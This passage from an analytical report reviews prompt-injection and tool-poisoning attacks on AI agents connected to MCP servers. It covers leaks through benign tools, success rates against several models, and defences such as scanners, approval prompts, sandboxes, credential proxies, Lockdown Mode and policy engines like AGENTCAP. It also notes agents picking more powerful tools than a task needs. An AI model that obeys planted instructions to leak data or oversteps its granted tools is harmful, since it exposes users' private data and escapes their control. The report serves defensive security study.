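The attack was demonstrated only once, with an author playing the victim, so there is no success rate. It also required the user to have connected a bank account and to have a valid login, which expires after 30 hours at Monzo. The user could have prevented the theft by refusing to install a stranger's weather server. A careful check of the bank's server would have found nothing wrong, so it is a mistake to vet only the servers that hold something valuable.

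Few users can vet every server well. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that MCP has no common marketplace or vetting process, and that the directories and hosting services often have no AI security team. An attacker can give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one, so that the host calls it instead. An attacker can also publish a useful server, wait until people depend on it and then add malicious code in an update. Keeping the reviewed version of a local server would prevent this, but users would miss security fixes. The operator of a remote server can change it without the user installing anything.

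One design in the survey lets only administrators register servers, gives each server a trust score and issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The narrow permissions limit the damage even when the score is wrong, so they aren't really a form of vetting.

Vetting also helps somewhat against the misuse of benign servers, because established maintainers are more likely to fix flaws, as Anthropic's maintainers did with the Git server. But it can't rule out a stranger's text reaching the agent through the server. If anything, the best-known services carry more of that text, because more strangers can write to them.

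### What scanners look for

In tool poisoning, a tool's description can contain malicious instructions even when its code is harmless, so a reviewer who reads only the code will miss the attack.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested how often such descriptions work. They wrote 32 poisoned tools covering six kinds of harm, including leaked credentials, unauthorised emails and deleted files, and connected them alongside honest tools to an agent in a sandbox. The user's request was always harmless. An attack counted as a success only if it left evidence in the sandbox, such as a new file or log entry, which a person then verified. They ran each case five times on each of eight models.

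The attacks succeeded in 72% of runs with the most resistant model, Qwen3 32B, and in nearly all runs with GPT-4o. Every model completed more than 90% of the users' requests, so most users would have noticed nothing wrong. Poisoning an established tool worked more often than introducing a new one (95% versus 83%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' trust in familiar tools, but the two groups of attacks also disguised their instructions differently, which could explain the gap equally well.

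The exact percentages warrant some caution. For the attacks on established tools, the paper reports a 99.8% success rate against several models, which no whole number of successes in 160 or fewer runs can produce. All eight models also date from 2025 or earlier. The broad finding that those models usually followed a poisoned description doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

Liu and colleagues then put a filter based on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, in front of two of the models. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% with GPT-4o and rose from 98.0% to 99.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the rise is too small to mean much. Their plausible explanation for the weak effect is that a poisoned description presents the harmful step as something the tool needs in order to work, so a filter for openly malicious content has little to detect. Some models noticed the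 damage afterwards and tried to reverse it, which can restore a deleted file but can't undo the leak of a key.

Scanners built for MCP examine descriptions more closely. Wang and colleagues describe several. MCP-Guard compares text with known attack patterns, runs a neural network trained on MCP attacks and sends doubtful cases to a language model. MCP-Scan checks a host's configuration and monitors its traffic, looking for injected instructions and unauthorised changes to tools. McpSafetyScanner uses a team of agents to probe a server through the server's own tools. These programs probably catch careless attackers more reliably than patient ones. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *MCP-ITP* (2026), a detector flagged as few as 0.3% of descriptions that the researchers had tuned to evade detection.

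Scanners can also find honest mistakes in code, such as a missing path check or a flaw that lets callers run commands. This is the most direct way they make benign servers safer.

### Why a clean scan doesn't rule out a leak

A user who installs only servers with clean scans may conclude that the agent can't leak data. The argument against that conclusion runs as follows:

1. A scan for intent looks for signs of malice, such as hidden instructions or code that secretly sends data away.
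2. A benign server has no such signs.
3. A benign server can still take part in a leak, because the leak arises from outside text and from the combination of tools connected to the agent.
4. A clean scan is therefore the expected result whether or not a leak is possible, and it can't rule one out.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Zhao and colleagues' chains and the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations support that step. In each case, a scan at installation would have run too early to examine the planted text. A scan of one server would also have missed any other servers the user had connected.

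Bayes' rule gives the same result. Let *C* be a clean scan, and let *L* mean that planted text could make this agent leak data through its tools. Then

P(*L* | *C*) / P(not *L* | *C*) = [P(*C* | *L*) / P(*C* | not *L*)] × P(*L*) / P(not *L*).

If the servers are benign and the scan looks only for malice, a clean result is about equally likely with or without *L*. The fraction in square brackets is then close to 1, so the odds of *L* barely change. A clean scan does make it less likely that a server is malicious, which lowers the total risk. It is therefore very useful to a user who mainly fears malicious servers, but almost no help to one who mainly fears a planted bug report.

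Besides checking for malicious intent, scanners could list what each tool can do and warn about dangerous combinations. This is a good idea, and MCP-SEC and SCAN-MCP already do part of it.

But a scanner of this kind no longer judges intent. It should give the same warning about a file reader from Anthropic as about an identical one from an unknown developer, because the maker's reputation doesn't affect what the tool can read. Proposing such a scanner therefore means accepting the conclusion and using a different test. That test has to run on the host, because a public directory can scan a server once for everybody, but only the host has the list of servers a particular user has combined.

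Such a scan will warn about most useful assistants, so people need a way to act on the warning. Croce and South propose that servers declare at installation which other servers they need to interact with, and that users be able to mark a server as sensitive and restrict how others use it. With that restriction on the bank's server, a weather server could have run beside it without using it.

Knowing what a tool is for is still useful. Huang and colleagues' test for laundering depends on it, and the maker's purpose helps determine the minimum access the tool needs. But that purpose is a poor guide to what the tool will do once a stranger can influence its arguments.

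### Asking the user to approve each call

Requiring a user to approve each tool call before it runs can stop a leak that no scan could have predicted. A user who reads the call's arguments may spot an unknown recipient or an unrelated file, but can't tell which piece of text led the model to propose the call. Each step of a leak also gets its own approval request, and each may look reasonable. For example, a request to read a file doesn't show that the model will later try to send the contents somewhere.

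In Croce and South's demonstration, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent out the bank balance, and the user approved them all. That user was one of the researchers, so their approval shows only that the confirmation requests fitted the story of a personalised forecast. The researchers assumed that a real user would also have approved the calls.

Many users never see the approval prompts. Zhao and colleagues take their figures on automatic approval from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its coding agent, but slightly misdescribe the study. The Decoder reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of *sessions*, not that 20% of new users approve everything. The figure for experienced users, over 40%, presumably also counts sessions.

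*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the setting to suit them as they got to know the product. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching and stepping in works better for programming mistakes, which people can usually undo, than for leaks, which may take a single tool call.

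Users who do see the prompts approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Although they might object to a plan for many reasons besides danger, the contrast suggests that people think harder about one large question than about dozens of small ones.

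An experiment in the same post gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed.

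The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own classifier. The commands were openly dangerous, though, while a leak through ordinary tools can look like routine work, so people might do even worse at spotting one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two alternatives to constant permission prompts. A sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure every new capability. Turning off all permission checks is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is meant as a compromise, in which a classifier reviews each call and blocks those that look destructive or send data where it shouldn't go. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers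 in August 2026.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks that included data theft. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic notes that these attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points, so the miss rate in ordinary use may differ. The classifier judges individual calls and their destinations rather than the tool's maker, which makes it an early form of authorisation outside the model.

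### Relying on the model to refuse

A model that always recognised and ignored planted instructions would make many of these precautions unnecessary. Models have improved a great deal since the 2025 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, but the size of the improvement depends on how the tester attacks them. Some tests use a fixed set of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker that revises its text based on what has worked.

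The security firm Gray Swan maintains a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

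The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which one attempt worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were not independent. Evidently, almost all attacks fail in some situations but soon succeed in others, and users can't tell from an average which kind of situation they are in.

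Fixed benchmarks also become outdated. The Decoder earlier reported a figure of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5, which had risen to 4.8% by September. In the meantime, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and began testing with filters that pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

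The test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on those same scenarios. The table compares the fixed benchmark with the newest and strongest version of Shade. The fixed columns give the chance of at least one success, and the Shade columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded. Probes are separate detectors that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them.

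| Model | Fixed, 1 attempt | Fixed, 10 attempts | Fixed, 15 attempts | Shade, no probes | Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Even with the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. An older version of Shade had succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes. The rate rose to 90.9% on the same model and scenarios because the attacker was better trained. A low success rate can therefore reflect weak attacks rather than a strong model.

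Fable 5.1 may resist attacks better than its Shade score indicates. A filter sent about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8 because they appeared to concern hacking, and every successful attack was against that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with ones that were easier to resist. A customer's protection still depends on which model answers the request.

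Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a popular product with standard tools, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it unobserved.

Results also vary with the kind of task. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. By September the pattern had reversed. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in a graphical interface, while Shade's newest version for coding tasks succeeded more often than not.

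Some evidence from web browsers supports The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection. Anthropic later tested the model in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks worked in seven environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts through a browser against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and every attempt failed. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.8% of attempts with its own automatic reviewer and in 19.0% with full access. But both tests used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and neither let the attacker adapt to the model under test. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

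Resistance to injection does not always improve with each release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and the researchers say Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test the company reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so even the September figures for Fable 5.1 describe a superseded model.

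Anthropic doesn't treat model resistance as sufficient either. It says auto mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible if such reviews are rare, since the testers who performed worst in Anthropic's experiment had already answered at least 50 prompts.

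## Removing credentials and outbound access

Results from tests of a model's resistance vary widely with how well practised the attacker is. Removing a capability avoids this problem, because an agent can't leak a key it never received or send email without a mail tool. However, the agent can then do less, and the protection fails if somebody overlooks another route to the same result. The main methods, from most to least drastic, are leaving out a tool, splitting the work between agents, narrowing the credentials, keeping them behind a proxy and restricting outbound traffic.

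### Leaving a tool out

A model can call only the tools its host provides, as long as the host rejects calls to any others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. A user asks who else is going to an event and wants their email addresses. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the unprotected agent followed it. The task needs only calendar and contact lookups, so an agent without a mail tool could have answered the question without being able to email the attacker.

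Shavit classed 44 of the benchmark's 69 tools as only reading the user's own data. Another 24 write something or act on the outside world, and one opens web pages, so it can send data out in a URL. An agent restricted to the 44 could still search a mailbox or check a bank balance, but it couldn't reply to an email or make a payment.

Agents are poor judges of which tools a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains and found that they commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Temporary failures of the weaker tool made this worse, and prompt instructions then helped only a little.

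Software can instead decide which tools an agent sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a filter that hides risky tools until the task needs them and a trusted step, such as the user's confirmation, has authorised their use. Their main test agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when all 100 tools were visible, and none succeeded with the filter. That follows from the design, since the program can't call a hidden tool. The more informative result is that the agent completed all its tasks with or without the filter, although the tasks were artificial and people had labelled every tool's risk in advance.

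The filter fails if planted text can forge the authorisation, and it doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once it is available. In one of Iyer and Babu's examples, reading an email makes the sending tool available. The agent would therefore read any instructions planted in that email just as it gained the means to carry them out.

An attacker can also use whatever tools remain. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built 13 test tasks with 12 tools and found that a list of permitted tools alone would let through 27 of 33 attack variants. Their attacks could alter a call the task needed anyway, for example by changing an email's recipients. A tool that runs any command is worse because it can replace most of the tools left out.

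### Splitting the work between agents

Some jobs need all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but not necessarily in one agent. A company might have one agent that searches the web but can't read private files, and another that reads the files but has no web access. Neither can send a private file to a stranger. The split fails if the web agent passes its notes to a file agent that can also send email, because text from the web then reaches an agent that can read private files and send them out.

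A stricter design, which *LACUNA* (2026) credits to Willison, uses two models. One plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the text but has no tools, and the planning model can pass its output along without seeing it. CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, develops this idea:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task.
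2. A second model, without tools, extracts values such as an address or a date from emails and web pages.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and refuses calls that would send private data somewhere the policy forbids.

With CaMeL, planted text can change a value in the program but can't add a step to it. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026).

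A loss of seven percentage points is modest for tasks that a planner can lay out in advance. The loss would probably be much larger for a request like "deal with whatever this email asks", because the planner can't write the program without knowing what the email says. An attacker can also supply a false value, such as the wrong bank details on an invoice. *LACUNA* points out that these designs can also fail partway through a program. If the software refuses the fourth step, the first three have already run.

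### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" extends the rule beyond data theft, the only harm that Willison's test covers.

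Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. With A and B, the assistant can read any email but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. With B and C, it can send messages freely but reads only mail from trusted senders. With A and C, it has no access to sensitive data, which might suit a test environment. An agent that needs all three properties in a single session should not work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

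An agent's configuration can also change during a session. The agent could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could not send out what it read in those systems.

Evoke Security (2025) objects that an agent with A and B may need human approval, and that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's experiment, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, supports this objection. The objection applies much less to the version with trusted recipients, because a fixed list doesn't depend on the user staying alert.

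The name also makes it easy to read too much into the rule. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, labels every pair of properties "Safe". But Meta warns in the article that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes, hold excessive privileges or give a wrong answer because of planted text, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

The rule applies to a single session, so it protects less if anything carries over to the next one. An agent might save notes from the web in one session and load them in a later one that has private data and a mail tool. Those notes should still count as untrustworthy input, but developers could easily forget where they came from.

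Even the two-property examples depend on the details of their restrictions. Meta's travel assistant can open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. Anthropic had a similar rule when Ayush Paul got data out of Claude by having it choose among ready-made links, so developers have to be strict about which sources they trust.

### Narrower credentials

If an agent needs access to a service, its operator can still limit which resources the token covers, which actions it permits and how long it lasts, and each limit prevents a different kind of misuse.

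A credential's scope determines what an attacker can reach through the agent. A GitHub token limited to one public repository gives an attacker no access to the private ones, as became clear in the argument over Invariant Labs' demonstration. A read-only token or a setting such as Supabase's read-only mode prevents an attacker from changing data but not from reading it.

A short token lifetime mainly protects against theft. Cline's unauthorised release came two weeks after the last signs of tampering, so if the token was stolen during the tampering, a one-day lifetime would have made it useless by then. But a short lifetime does almost nothing when the agent itself follows the attacker's instructions, because that takes seconds and the token is still valid. It also helps little if the agent can read the longer-lived secret that renews the token.

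OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. Narrowly scoped tokens reduce this problem but rarely eliminate it, because services define permissions broadly. For example, a mail service might offer permission to send mail, but not permission to send only a specific reply to a specific customer.

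Some credentials can be made less valuable instead of removed. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recommends giving coding agents only keys to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. A thief could still spend up to the limit but couldn't access the live system.

### Keeping the key behind a proxy

An agent can use a service without holding the credential for it. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic recommends running a proxy outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. The credential stays in one place, and the proxy can log every use of it.

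A proxy can't add a key to an encrypted request, because it can't read the request. The proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but then programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, a tool server outside the sandbox can do the authenticated work. For instance, a Git server could take the agent's commands and pass them to a separate program that logs in to the remote repository.

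A proxy hides the key from the agent but doesn't stop the agent from using it. If planted text leads the agent to request every customer record, the proxy adds the key to that request as it would to any other. Still, the attacker loses access when the session ends, whereas a stolen key works until someone revokes it.

The proxy should also send each credential only to the service that needs it. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in outgoing requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user doesn't name the hosts that may receive a credential, the proxy in most cases substitutes it in requests to every allowed host. An agent that sent the placeholder to the wrong allowed host would then give that host the real credential.

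### Allowlists and Claude Code's sandbox

An outbound allowlist is the least restrictive of these measures because the agent keeps its tools and data and loses access only to unapproved destinations. The list works only if the agent cannot bypass it, so a typical design gives the sandbox no direct network connection and routes all traffic through a proxy that refuses unlisted destinations.

An allowlist blocks requests to an attacker's own site, but not to an approved site where the attacker has an account or can read what arrives. Data got out of Claude Cowork and Antigravity this way. Anthropic warns that the agent can send data to any allowed domain. It also notes that a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the destination name it receives, so code in the sandbox may be able to disguise the real destination.

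The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox, so its restrictions apply whatever the model does. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and the list of permitted domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code usually asks the user or has a classifier decide, though a stricter setting blocks the domain outright.

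By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials. There is no built-in list of files and environment variables to block, so the user has to write one.

The larger gap is that the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The sandbox would therefore not affect the chain that Zhao and colleagues found most successful, which combined a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail. Anthropic advises running Claude Code itself in a container or a virtual machine to put everything inside one boundary. Huang and colleagues confined the tool server in a similar way in their three-test study, and this blocked the file theft.

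### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers this approach as a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode. The setting removes most of the ways ChatGPT can contact the outside world, but does not change the model itself. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and health customers, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

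OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the features that the mode disables or limits. Agent mode and deep research, which carry out long tasks on the web, are off. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or fetch images from the web, and it may not display images in ordinary replies. Users can't give code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, access to the network. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, but results may be out of date or missing.

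Users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. The assistant therefore remains useful for analysing a confidential contract but is poorly suited to booking a trip.

Connected apps are the main complication. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and the administrator chooses which to keep. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps, and against letting even trusted apps write where outsiders might see the result. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky because reading has no side effects, but notes that the app can still supply the sensitive data that an attack exposes.

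That advice again relies on trust in an app's maker, but the administrator must also judge who can see what the app writes. The GitHub server would fail this test if it could write to public repositories, even though its maker is reputable.

OpenAI doesn't claim that Lockdown Mode stops prompt injection. Planted text in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. The company also says some risk of exfiltration remains, through enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" or new techniques. It gives no measured success rate for attacks with the mode on. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, and it has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

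Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool, but took its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that the mode suits people at elevated risk, for whom the loss of function is worthwhile. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* also considers the loss worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, but says the mode removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful.

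### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose that an email assistant follows 1% of the injections it reads and has exactly one tool that can send data out. An attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

A model ten times as resistant would bring this down to about 10%. The attacker could raise it back to 63% by making 1,000 attempts, which is easy if the attempts are emails.

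Now suppose the user disconnects the sending tool. The model still follows about one injection in 100 and may give false answers or delete something as a result, but no data leaves, whether there are 100 attempts or 100,000.

This changes completely if the assistant has another way to send data out, such as displaying images from outside addresses. An attacker who knows about it again has a 63% chance of success. If administrators overlook such a route at one company in ten, the average risk is about 6%, but that company is as exposed as if it had done nothing, while the other nine are safe from exfiltration.

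Gray Swan's measurements showed that real attempts are not fully independent, so 63% is too high for a model that follows 1% of injections on average. The overlooked exit is realistic, however. Willison describes an example that Abi Raghuram found in the AI agent in Notion, a program for notes and shared documents. The agent's web search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, so hidden text in a PDF could make the agent put a company's client list into an address and send it out.

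### Removal and trust on the same tasks

No published experiment appears to compare removing capabilities with vetting a server's publisher. Benign servers would all pass the vetting, so the result for them is easy to predict. There is also little research on outbound controls. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only one paper in its category for them.

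Three studies compare limiting an agent's capabilities with trying to make the model resist prompt injection. *Silent Egress* (2026) gave a small open model a secret and asked it to summarise web pages containing planted instructions, with 30 runs per defence. Shavit rescored recorded runs of GPT-4o on 76 AgentDojo tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attacks per defence on each of two small open models.

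| Study and model | No defence | Warnings or marked text | Detector | Capabilities limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Egress*, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 57–100% | not tested | 0% (domain allowlist) |
| Shavit, GPT-4o | 45.7% | 40.2% | 7.9% | 6.5% (tools chosen per task) |
| Aljumaily and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 65% | 12% | 1.3% (actions limited to the task) |
| Aljumaily and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 55% | 0% | 7.7% (actions limited to the task) |

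Each row measures something slightly different, from secrets that left the machine to harmful calls that nothing blocked, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

In *Silent Egress*, which has the clearest result, the model tried to send the secret in every run with the allowlist on, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. When the defense was a warning in the prompt, more than half of the runs still leaked the secret. But the attacker's domain wasn't on the allowlist, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an approved site can forward data to an attacker.

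In Shavit's comparison, the tool filter is a language model that picks the tools for a task before the agent reads anything untrusted. It stopped only slightly more attacks than the detector, but it did not reduce the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. With the detector, the agent completed only 42.1% of them. The comparison used GPT-4o, which is an old model, and in a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The case for removal on these tasks is therefore weaker now than it appears from the table.

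The bottom row is evidence against removal. On the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack, while 7.7% got past the limits on actions. In the researchers' simulations, attacks that got past such limits mostly put false or misleading text in reports and emails that the task permitted, so the failures on the larger model may have been minor. The real attacks also used fixed wording. Aljumaily and colleagues expected a persistent attacker to wear down the detector, but they only simulated this, and their results for the larger model contradicted the assumption behind the simulation.

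Shavit found that a list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while Aljumaily and colleagues found that such a list let most attack variants through. The results probably differ because AgentDojo's attacks often call for a tool the task doesn't need. An attacker who knows the task can target the tools it does need, and Shavit did not test attacks adapted to the defence.

### What useful agents lose

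The obvious objection to removing credentials and outbound access is that people want agents because they combine private data, outside information and the ability to act. How much people lose without that combination depends heavily on the work they want done.

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed traffic to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and took away administrator privileges. Every agent did worse under the policy, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Average costs rose by 16% to 167% because agents spent time working around the restrictions, for example by building a program from source when they couldn't download it.

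The allowlist was probably not the main cause of the drop in success. Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy, but only one of them because of blocked traffic alone. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost only administrator privileges, and to 65.1% under the full policy. Adding the allowlist, read-only files and further limits on privileges therefore lowered success by less than two more points. The study didn't measure how many attacks the policy would stop. The policy let agents read files everywhere, so it restricted tampering more than it protected secrets.

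An allowlist suits coding because most of what a programmer downloads comes from a few well-known places. For research on the open web, nobody can list in advance the sites that a good answer will need, so an allowlist doesn't suit it. A research agent can often do without private data instead, as in Meta's example of one whose browser isn't logged in to anything.

Many other jobs need all three capabilities at some point, but the user can take over one of them. For example, an email assistant can write drafts and leave the user to send them, which still saves most of the work. This protects users only if they read the drafts, but they are more likely to read an email sent in their own name than to read each of dozens of requests to approve a command.

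How much function to give up also depends on what there is to lose and on how good the model is. Someone with nothing confidential on their machine might reasonably prefer a full-featured agent, especially after every attack failed in Trajectory Labs' test of Claude's auto mode. Willison would love to believe that result but wants more independent confirmation, and plans to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

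Some tasks require an agent to read what strangers write, look up private data and send messages. For example, a company may want an agent to answer customers overnight using their account records, with nobody checking the drafts. The company can limit the agent's token to the customer who wrote in and hide the key behind a proxy, but the agent must still send replies, and it might put something in them that it shouldn't.

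## Authorising each call when a capability must stay

A sandbox that lets the overnight support agent send mail can't stop planted text from leaking sensitive data in a plausible-looking email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. The remaining option is to let the agent keep its tools and have a program outside the model decide whether to allow each call. The model then only proposes calls, and planted text can't change the program's rules.

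Rules about tools alone aren't enough, as Aljumaily and colleagues found, so the program also has to check what each call contains.

### A payment through AGENTCAP

In November 2026, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, described a system of this kind that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to send a friend £50 and gives the friend's account number. The agent looks up the balance and recent transactions, and one transaction's description contains planted text about paying somebody else. Under the example policy for payments, each proposed payment goes through these steps:

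1. The model proposes the payment, with a recipient and an amount, and declares a purpose from a fixed list.
2. The policy engine, an ordinary program, confirms that the agent isn't suspended and that the policy covers the tool.
3. The engine checks where the recipient's account number came from.
4. It checks that the policy permits the declared purpose, that the agent's trust score is high enough, that the agent has already looked up the balance, and that the new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.
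5. If every check passes, the engine signs a capability token, which is valid for one payment and expires after 30 seconds.
6. A gateway in front of the bank's tool server verifies the token and forwards the call.

The third step does the most to stop the theft. The policy writer marks the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text such as transaction descriptions as untrusted. AGENTCAP records which values each source supplied and refuses a protected argument if it appeared only in untrusted text. The friend's account number passes because the user typed it, even if it also appears in a transaction. AGENTCAP refuses the attacker's number because it appears only in the planted text, however convincing that text is.

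The declared purpose is weaker protection because a hijacked model can declare any purpose on the list. Short-lived tokens also give little protection by themselves. In one controlled test, a system that limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out, while AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work.

The gateway's final check confirms that the token is genuine, current and unspent, belongs to this agent, and matches the action and resource. But the token's listed fields don't include the recipient or the amount, so the design relies on the component that forwards the agent's calls to send exactly the arguments the engine checked. That seems reasonable against an attacker who can only plant text. A more practical worry is that the example policy protects only the recipient, so planted text could still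 change the amount.

The trust score may also cause trouble. It starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or anomalous call, to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, at which point AGENTCAP suspends the agent. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Since the example policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, a single refusal would block them until the agent had made 79 normal calls:

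1 − 0.44 × 0.99^79 ≈ 0.801.

An attacker who only triggers a refusal could stop the agent from paying anyone for a while, though that is much better than a theft. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that a legitimate request still went through under all 23 settings they tried, but each trial included only one such request.

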